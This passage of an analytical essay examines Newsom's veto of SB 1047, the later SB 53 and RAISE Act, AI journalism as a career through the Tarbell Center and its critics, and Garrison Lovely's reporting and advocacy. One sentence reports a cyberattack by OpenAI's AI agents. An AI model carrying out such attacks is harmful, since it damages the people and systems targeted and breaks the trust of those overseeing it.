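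Newsom also objected that the bill lacked a basis in evidence. He wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and flexible enough to keep up with them. Zoe Lofgren, who had organised the congressional letter against the bill, also called for rules based on "empirical data" when she praised the veto (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The bill was somewhat more flexible than Newsom implied, because a state agency would have reset its computing thresholds from 2027.

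He wrote less about the economy, though he opened by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and later warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public good.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He rejected OpenAI and Lofgren's argument that California should leave the matter to the federal government, writing that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

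### Lovely's explanation

Lovely thought the industry had won by applying pressure. In Jacobin, he repeated that AI companies mainly objected to liability. He added that they could not say this openly, so they made other arguments, often against outdated versions of the bill. He called the national Democrats who opposed the bill the industry's most powerful allies. In a Guardian opinion article on 16 October, he wrote that the "death knell" had probably come from Nancy Pelosi.

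He traced the argument from one opponent to the next. Andreessen Horowitz made claims about the bill, some of which Fei-Fei Li repeated in Fortune. The congressional letter cited her article, and Pelosi's statement cited both. The Guardian article adds that an Andreessen Horowitz partner was the first to publish the letter. *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* describes the same sequence and calls it extremely unusual for politicians in Washington to comment on a state bill in this way.

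The citations show that the opponents used one another's arguments, but not that the later ones were insincere. The filmmaker also met many start-up founders who were genuinely worried about open-source AI. More importantly, the citations go no further than Pelosi, and Lovely had no document or witness to show that she had persuaded Newsom.

*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a news report on the veto, offers some circumstantial support. It describes Pelosi as close to Newsom and says she praised him less than an hour after the veto. It also reports that Lofgren wrote to Newsom and the Assembly's Speaker to oppose the bill, and personally urged other lawmakers to vote no. Yet the Democratic legislature passed the bill easily after Pelosi had come out against it, and Newsom rejected one of Lofgren's main arguments, that Congress should handle the issue. Opposition from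 prominent Democrats may have made it easier for him to veto the bill, which is a weaker claim than that it decided the matter.

Lovely also mentioned speculation about Pelosi's motives. Wiener hoped to run for Pelosi's seat in Congress when she retired, and her daughter Christine was a likely rival. Even if Pelosi wanted to hold Wiener back, that would explain her statement but not Newsom's decision.

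### Other explanations

Newsom's own remarks are the best evidence that he feared for the state's economy. "I want to maintain our dominance", he told the audience at Dreamforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, so its budget rises and falls with the technology industry. In a text message quoted in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, gave this dependence as one reason that Newsom was unlikely to sign.

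The stock market's reaction to the veto casts some doubt on this fear. The day before, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so if investors had expected it to do serious damage, shares in AI companies should have risen when Newsom vetoed it. Astral Codex Ten found that four large AI stocks rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the NASDAQ. This suggests that investors did not expect the bill to hurt the biggest companies much, but it is weaker evidence about privately held start-ups.

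Cutler's other reason was the amount of organised local opposition. Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor, had supported both Newsom and Wiener but opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that he was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the recall. Opponents had also hired lobbyists with ties to the governor. They could therefore reach Newsom more directly than Pelosi could through a public statement. Their involvement fits Lovely's broad claim about industry pressure but not his emphasis on national Democrats. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blamed this group for the veto.

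The money and the connections are documented, but their effect on Newsom is a guess. Some of the celebrities who wanted him to sign had also been donors. Earlier that year he had signed a bill limiting "addictive" social media feeds for children, over the opposition of NetChoice and another technology trade group. But he had also twice vetoed bills that would have required human operators in self-driving trucks.

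Newsom may also have been unsure what the bill would do and chosen what looked like the safer course. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested this to the public broadcaster KQED in *California Blinks*. He said that few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's effect on the industry, and that many people in the industry were calling it dangerous. Newsom sounded undecided days before the veto, when he told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but an undecided governor would be open to the kind of lobbying that Lovely described.

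Others pointed to Newsom's political ambitions. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had once worked for Wiener, said that a politician thinking of running for president would be afraid to anger technology donors. KQED treated this as speculation and noted that Newsom's presidential hopes were presumably on hold while Kamala Harris was running. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* reported a similar argument about AI bills in general. In 2026 a legislative consultant told students that a governor who might seek federal office would not want to cause a recession by hurting the industry.

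Newsom may also simply have thought SB 1047 was a bad bill. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the bill was too sweeping and the veto wise. He noted that hardly anyone had debated the rule requiring data centres to check their customers' identities, which he saw as a sign of how much the bill covered at once.

Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill was moving through the legislature, which counts against the idea that drafting was Newsom's main concern. When Newsom vetoed the second self-driving truck bill that same weekend, he said that he had offered amendments and that its supporters had rejected them. If he had mainly wanted SB 1047 to cover smaller models or risky uses, his staff could have asked Wiener for those changes too.

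### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI safeguards, with Li among its leaders. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, doubted that the group would achieve anything meaningful, because it included outspoken opponents of SB 1047. Li replied that it would be stranger to leave out the people building AI.

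Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was partly based on the experts' report, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to Gutierrez's *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, he said the bill struck the right balance by working with AI companies without "submitting to industry".

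SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law that requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. It does not include SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developer publishes a redacted copy | Developer publishes its protocols |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
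| General duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Civil penalties | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | For failing to comply with the law |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

Several of the changes, including the longer deadline for reporting incidents, match what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED reported in *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

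New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers, a business news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline SB 1047 would have set. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, while the limit under SB 1047 would have been at least $10 million.

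Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 is hard to accept, because he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and a year later signed SB 53, a law aimed at the largest companies. His request for more evidence is more credible, because he asked for an expert report and then signed a bill that drew on it.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most on liability, which Lovely had identified as the industry's real objection. SB 53 therefore fits his view that Newsom would not impose on AI companies what they most wanted to avoid. It fits the economic explanation equally well, since a governor worried about jobs and tax revenue would also prefer a law that has companies disclose their plans and costs them little. It does not support the idea that Pelosi decided the veto.

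## Journalism as a career for people worried about AI, 2023 to 2026

The Tarbell Center is a nonprofit that trains, funds and places journalists who cover AI. In a 2025 public appeal for donations, it cited the lobbying over SB 1047 as an example of corporate influence that investigative reporters could expose. Lovely had covered that lobbying as a freelancer the year before, and Tarbell wants many more people to do this work. When it invited applications for the 2024 Tarbell Fellowship, it called journalism a career "neglected by those interested in reducing risks from advanced AI".

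### The case for becoming a reporter

Supporters of this career can point to reporting that made a difference. Vox revealed that OpenAI had restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and the company changed them. The technology site 404 Media reported that an AI platform funded by a16z was generating images that might count as child pornography, and a cloud computing company stopped working with the platform. Both companies acted soon after the stories appeared, which makes it plausible that the reporting caused the changes.

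Other examples are weaker. Coverage of the EU's AI Act by the news site Euractiv may have helped keep general-purpose models within the law's scope, but the evidence is anecdotal. Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay on the race to "God-like AI" reportedly helped create the political will for a British government taskforce on AI, but Hogarth was a technology investor, and the government then chose him to chair the taskforce. A fair assessment of journalism as a career would also count the investigations that had no effect.

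The argument is stronger if few people are doing the work. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Tarbell's newsletter Transformer, estimated in early 2025 that about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, not counting Tarbell's own fellows. Those numbers have probably risen since. In a field that small, one more reporter may well find a story that nobody else would have written. Without Lovely's work on the California Chamber of Commerce poll, for example, voters and legislators might have seen only the headline result before the final votes.

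Supporters also claim that AI safety funders value one more AI journalist above one more policy or technical researcher. This claim probably comes from *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, in which a blogger asked readers with experience in AI safety, especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of things a funder might pay for. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 replies. One commenter calculated from them that respondents valued a typical AI journalist at 1.2 times a typical technical researcher and 1.7 times a typical policy specialist.

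This is weak evidence for the claim. The respondents were blog readers, and not all of them gave out grants. The blogger used an average researcher as the unit of comparison, so we can't infer much from the answers about the next person to join either field. The answers also implied that it would take 93 typical policy specialists to improve American AI policy by five percentage points, which suggests a lot of guesswork. The blogger recommended using the results only as "a very rough starting point".

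Another doubt is whether enough people still read the news. Tarbell concentrates on established outlets and leaves podcasts and social media to others. Sawyer Bernath, its operations director, defends this choice in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025) by arguing that people in every other medium mostly discuss events that a reporter had to verify first.

Someone with a job at an AI company may get more attention by speaking out than by retraining as a reporter. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on social media that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lovely wrote in Obsolete that the message had broken through "in a way nothing else ever has", with more than 100 million views in a day. But he noted that Coxon spoke after weeks of heavy news coverage of a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI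 agents, so reporters may have made people more receptive to the warning.

Tarbell's staff distinguish journalism from advocacy, which aims for a particular decision such as the passage of a bill. They think a journalist starts with questions, and that anyone who mainly wants to promote a conclusion should choose another career. Bernath writes that Tarbell is probably wrong about some things and would never find out if it funded only people who agreed with it. He also makes a tactical argument that critics would accuse Tarbell of manipulating the press, "and they'd be right", if it filled newsrooms with reporters who shared its fear of extinction.

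Tarbell has not always kept to this position when recruiting. For its 2025 class, the Tarbell Fellowship sought people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later it sought people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology, which could include sceptics. In both calls, it told applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which comes close to describing advocacy.

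Tarbell also lists it as a problem that many journalists doubt AI could transform society within 20 years. People sympathetic to its work have objected that such doubt is legitimate. They want more reporters, whether sceptics or believers, to give reasons for their views on AI instead of rewriting press releases or expressing a dislike of Silicon Valley.

### Routes and pay

The Tarbell fellowship is the most structured way into AI journalism. Fellows study AI and journalism, attend a summit, and then spend nine months in a newsroom such as The Guardian, Bloomberg or TIME. Tarbell pays them, and the pay has risen a lot.

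| | 2024 fellowship | 2026 fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8-week online course, about 10 hours a week | 10 weeks of intensive training |
| Summit | Two weeks in Oxford | One week in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Newsroom placement | 9 months | 9 months |
| Stipend | $35,000–50,000 | $60,000–80,000 |
| Stipend for senior fellows | None offered | $90,000–110,000 |

Tarbell chose seven fellows from more than 950 applicants for its first class, in 2023. For 2026, it planned 20 places and expected its staff to read over 2,000 applications, so the odds were still about one in a hundred. Most people are therefore deciding whether to spend time on an application, and they need another plan if it fails.

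Tarbell's full-time fellowship doesn't guarantee a career in journalism. By September 2025, 42 percent of those who had completed it had found journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had stayed at their host newsroom with additional funding from Tarbell, or had left journalism. The early classes were small, so this percentage describes only a handful of people.

A second route is to work for a specialist newsletter. Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, had a Tarbell residency in 2024 that turned into a permanent job running Transformer. Transformer had about 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, and Tarbell hoped to reach more than 40,000 with a team of five. Foundations fund the newsletter, and it carries no advertising.

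Timothy Lee funds his newsletter, Understanding AI, differently. He explains in his *Disclosure Statement* (2026) that it has been his full-time job since March 2023, has no outside donors or investors, and has provided over 90 percent of his income since the start of 2024. So a writer can live on subscriptions, although Lee already had many years of experience. Even his newsletter has some connection with the foundations, because Tarbell listed it among the hosts for its 2025 fellows.

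Lovely took a third route, freelancing for magazines and news sites while writing a newsletter and a book. Freelancers can choose their subjects and say what they think, but they have to find their own funding. In June 2026, Tarbell invited reporters anywhere in the world to apply for grants of $1,000 to $20,000, which could also pay for their time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). A grant of that size could pay for an investigation but would not support a writer for long.

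### Tarbell's donors and their critics

Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Most of these groups give money because they think advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. A few other donors, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, have no obvious tie to that concern.

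Tarbell had nine full-time staff in October 2025 and was trying to raise an additional $6.4 million for its work in 2026. It planned to double its grants to reporters to $800,000 a year and to give $500,000 directly to newsrooms. Small donors could not have paid for this. One public appeal raised $28,650 through the site Manifund. Tarbell returned all of it in September 2026 after Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had been convicted in the FTX cryptocurrency fraud. Tarbell also refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, according to *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its page on a donation site.

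The best-known complaint came from OpenAI. In late 2025 NBC News reported that the company had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, revealed that OpenAI had then complained privately to NBC that Tarbell paid the reporter and that the Future of Life Institute helped to fund Tarbell. OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself. NBC added a note to the story about the connection.

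OpenAI had a point, since NBC should have told readers about this from the start, but the omission does not make the story wrong. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of answering its findings. Crosson said Tarbell keeps a strict firewall between its funding and the fellows' work and never directs what they cover. Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in decisions about coverage.

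Around the same time, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Its reporters reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects, but they did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same desks. Many of the stories they listed were about deepfakes, cheating, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the energy used by data centres, all subjects that worry plenty of people who have no interest in extinction risk.

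The firewall addresses the charge that donors dictate articles, but it cannot address the objection that they help decide which subjects get reporters. The Washington Examiner noted that NBC announced layoffs a month after taking on its fellow. A newsroom short of money will accept a free AI reporter even if its editors would rather have hired someone to cover schools. Tarbell also chooses the fellows, and for 2025 it asked for applicants who were worried about AI.

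Tani's own view was mixed. He thought that the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic and some favourable to AI. He still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by a group with a point of view, because public trust in the media was so low. (Semafor had itself taken on a Tarbell fellow that year and ended the arrangement after a few weeks without publishing anything by the fellow.)

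The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell, praised its fellows for reading his papers before interviewing him and for making fewer factual errors than most journalists. He said their questions were often critical. His testimony is useful evidence of their skill, though a researcher in the field may not notice a bias he shares.

Transformer is a harder case because it combines reporting with a declared outlook. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) says that it covers AI on the assumption that the technology might soon transform society and could pose serious risks. Transformer promises to disclose when a story involves a funder and to ask anyone it criticises for a response. Reporters may not cover a company where their spouse works or own shares in individual companies they cover. They do not have to disclose friendships, which is a gap in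 a field where many people know one another.

Its editors also let staff express their opinions. After the 2024 veto, Transformer accused opponents of SB 1047 of "outright lies". Newspapers and magazines routinely publish political opinion, so this does not disqualify Transformer as journalism. But it makes it difficult for Tarbell to present itself as a neutral supporter of reporting, even though Transformer's editors say they speak only for themselves.

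### Lovely's disclosures and the campaign's use of his work

Lovely also takes money from people worried about AI. He discloses on Obsolete's "about" page that JueYan Zhang partly funds the newsletter through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also gave to Tarbell in 2024. He says he keeps complete editorial independence. But he gives no date or amount for the grant, so readers cannot tell whether he had it while he was covering SB 1047, or how much he depends on it.

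Omidyar Network (2024), a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar, later became his other main backer. It named him a reporter in residence on 17 December, more than two months after the veto. Reporters in the programme get a monthly stipend and travel expenses for six months and keep full control of their work, according to Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program*. TIME's contributor page for Lovely mentioned the residency, but his current biography in The Nation mentions neither it nor the grant.

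Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a note in The Guardian quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. Lovely's coverage of Anthropic has been harsher than one would expect if this investment had influenced him. In 2025 he published an exclusive accusing the company of quietly retreating from its safety commitments, and an article on a copyright lawsuit that he thought could bankrupt it. Lovely's *Original reporting* lists both.

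The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells journalists in its widely used code of ethics to avoid conflicts of interest, disclose the ones they cannot avoid, and label advocacy and commentary. Lovely does fairly well on disclosure. Before Wiener introduced SB 1047, he wrote in Jacobin about his years in effective altruism, and he names his funder on his own site. But readers of his magazine articles may not know to look there, so a disclosure under each article would be better.

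Lovely's record on labelling is more mixed. His articles in Jacobin and his opinion piece in The Guardian were clearly not neutral reporting, but The Verge published him as a news reporter on the campaign for SB 1047 while he was arguing for the bill elsewhere. The code allows reporters to hold opinions, but readers had good reason here to want to know what his were.

Supporters of the bill found Lovely's news reporting useful. In September 2024 they ran a website that asked influencers to post videos urging Newsom to sign and offered scripts on request. Its "In The News" section listed three articles, including Lovely's Verge story about the union and the women's groups. After the veto, Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, reposted his Guardian article.

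Campaigners can use an article without its author's help, and a reporter who avoided every fact useful to one side could publish little. The Verge story was probably more useful to campaigners as news than it would have been as opinion, because it came from a technology site with no declared position. Lovely and his editors therefore had more reason to be open about his views.

### From reporting to open argument

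Over the next two years Lovely kept reporting but argued more openly. In 2025 the Pulitzer Center named him as an AI journalist worth following. In June 2026 he argued that leaked financial data from OpenAI had disproved the main claim of Ed Zitron, a prominent critic who thinks AI is a bubble. By July his newsletter's list of posts included one he had written under the headline "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence". He welcomed a large open letter from people in the AI industry but thought it did not go far enough.

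On 10 September 2026 The Guardian published Lovely's article "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down". Two weeks later The Nation published his "Freeze AI!", which drew lessons from the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons production. He was now asking for far more than SB 1047, which would have let companies keep building the largest models.

An article he published in Obsolete on the same day as the Guardian piece illustrates how he combines reporting and argument. It examined the links between OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund that spends millions of dollars against candidates who want to regulate AI. OpenAI said it had no affiliation with the fund. Lovely collected evidence from other reporters that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given the fund $25 million and that the company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had helped set it up. He also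 cited a text message in which the head of a sister organisation referred to OpenAI as a funder, which the company denied.

Lovely printed the denials and disclosed that one of the people he quoted worked for Encode, an advocacy group. He gave OpenAI less than a day to respond, asking for comment on a Wednesday afternoon and publishing before noon on Thursday. He concluded that the company's leaders want "to kill regulations using any means necessary". His evidence shows that senior people at OpenAI had close ties to the fund, but not that they approved of its worst tactics, such as the fake social media accounts that other reporters had linked to the sister organisation. He had similarly gone beyond his evidence when he accused a16z of lying in 2024.

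His book came out at the end of September 2026 as *Obsolete: The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It*. Its website quotes several early reactions. Publishers Weekly found enough evidence in the book to make "even enthusiastic AI boosters want to burn their electronics". Marina Bolotnikova, who interviewed Lovely for Vox, thought he rose above the "warring tribes" of AI's critics, a theme he had first developed in his Jacobin cover story. Christopher Webb was more restrained in Jacobin, calling the book an illuminating snapshot of the debate with "some sensible ideas".

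Publishers choose the most favorable lines for such pages, so the quotations are poor evidence that the book's arguments are sound. Jacobin and Vox had also published Lovely's work before. But the praise comes from people with quite different politics, including Greg Conti, a Princeton political theorist and editor at large of Compact, who called the book "easily the most important book in the world right now".

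Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, also recommends the book to anyone who wants to know "how we actually win". Leading the Future has opposed Bores, among other politicians, and Lovely mentioned him in his September article about the fund. Lovely should disclose the endorsement when he writes about Bores.
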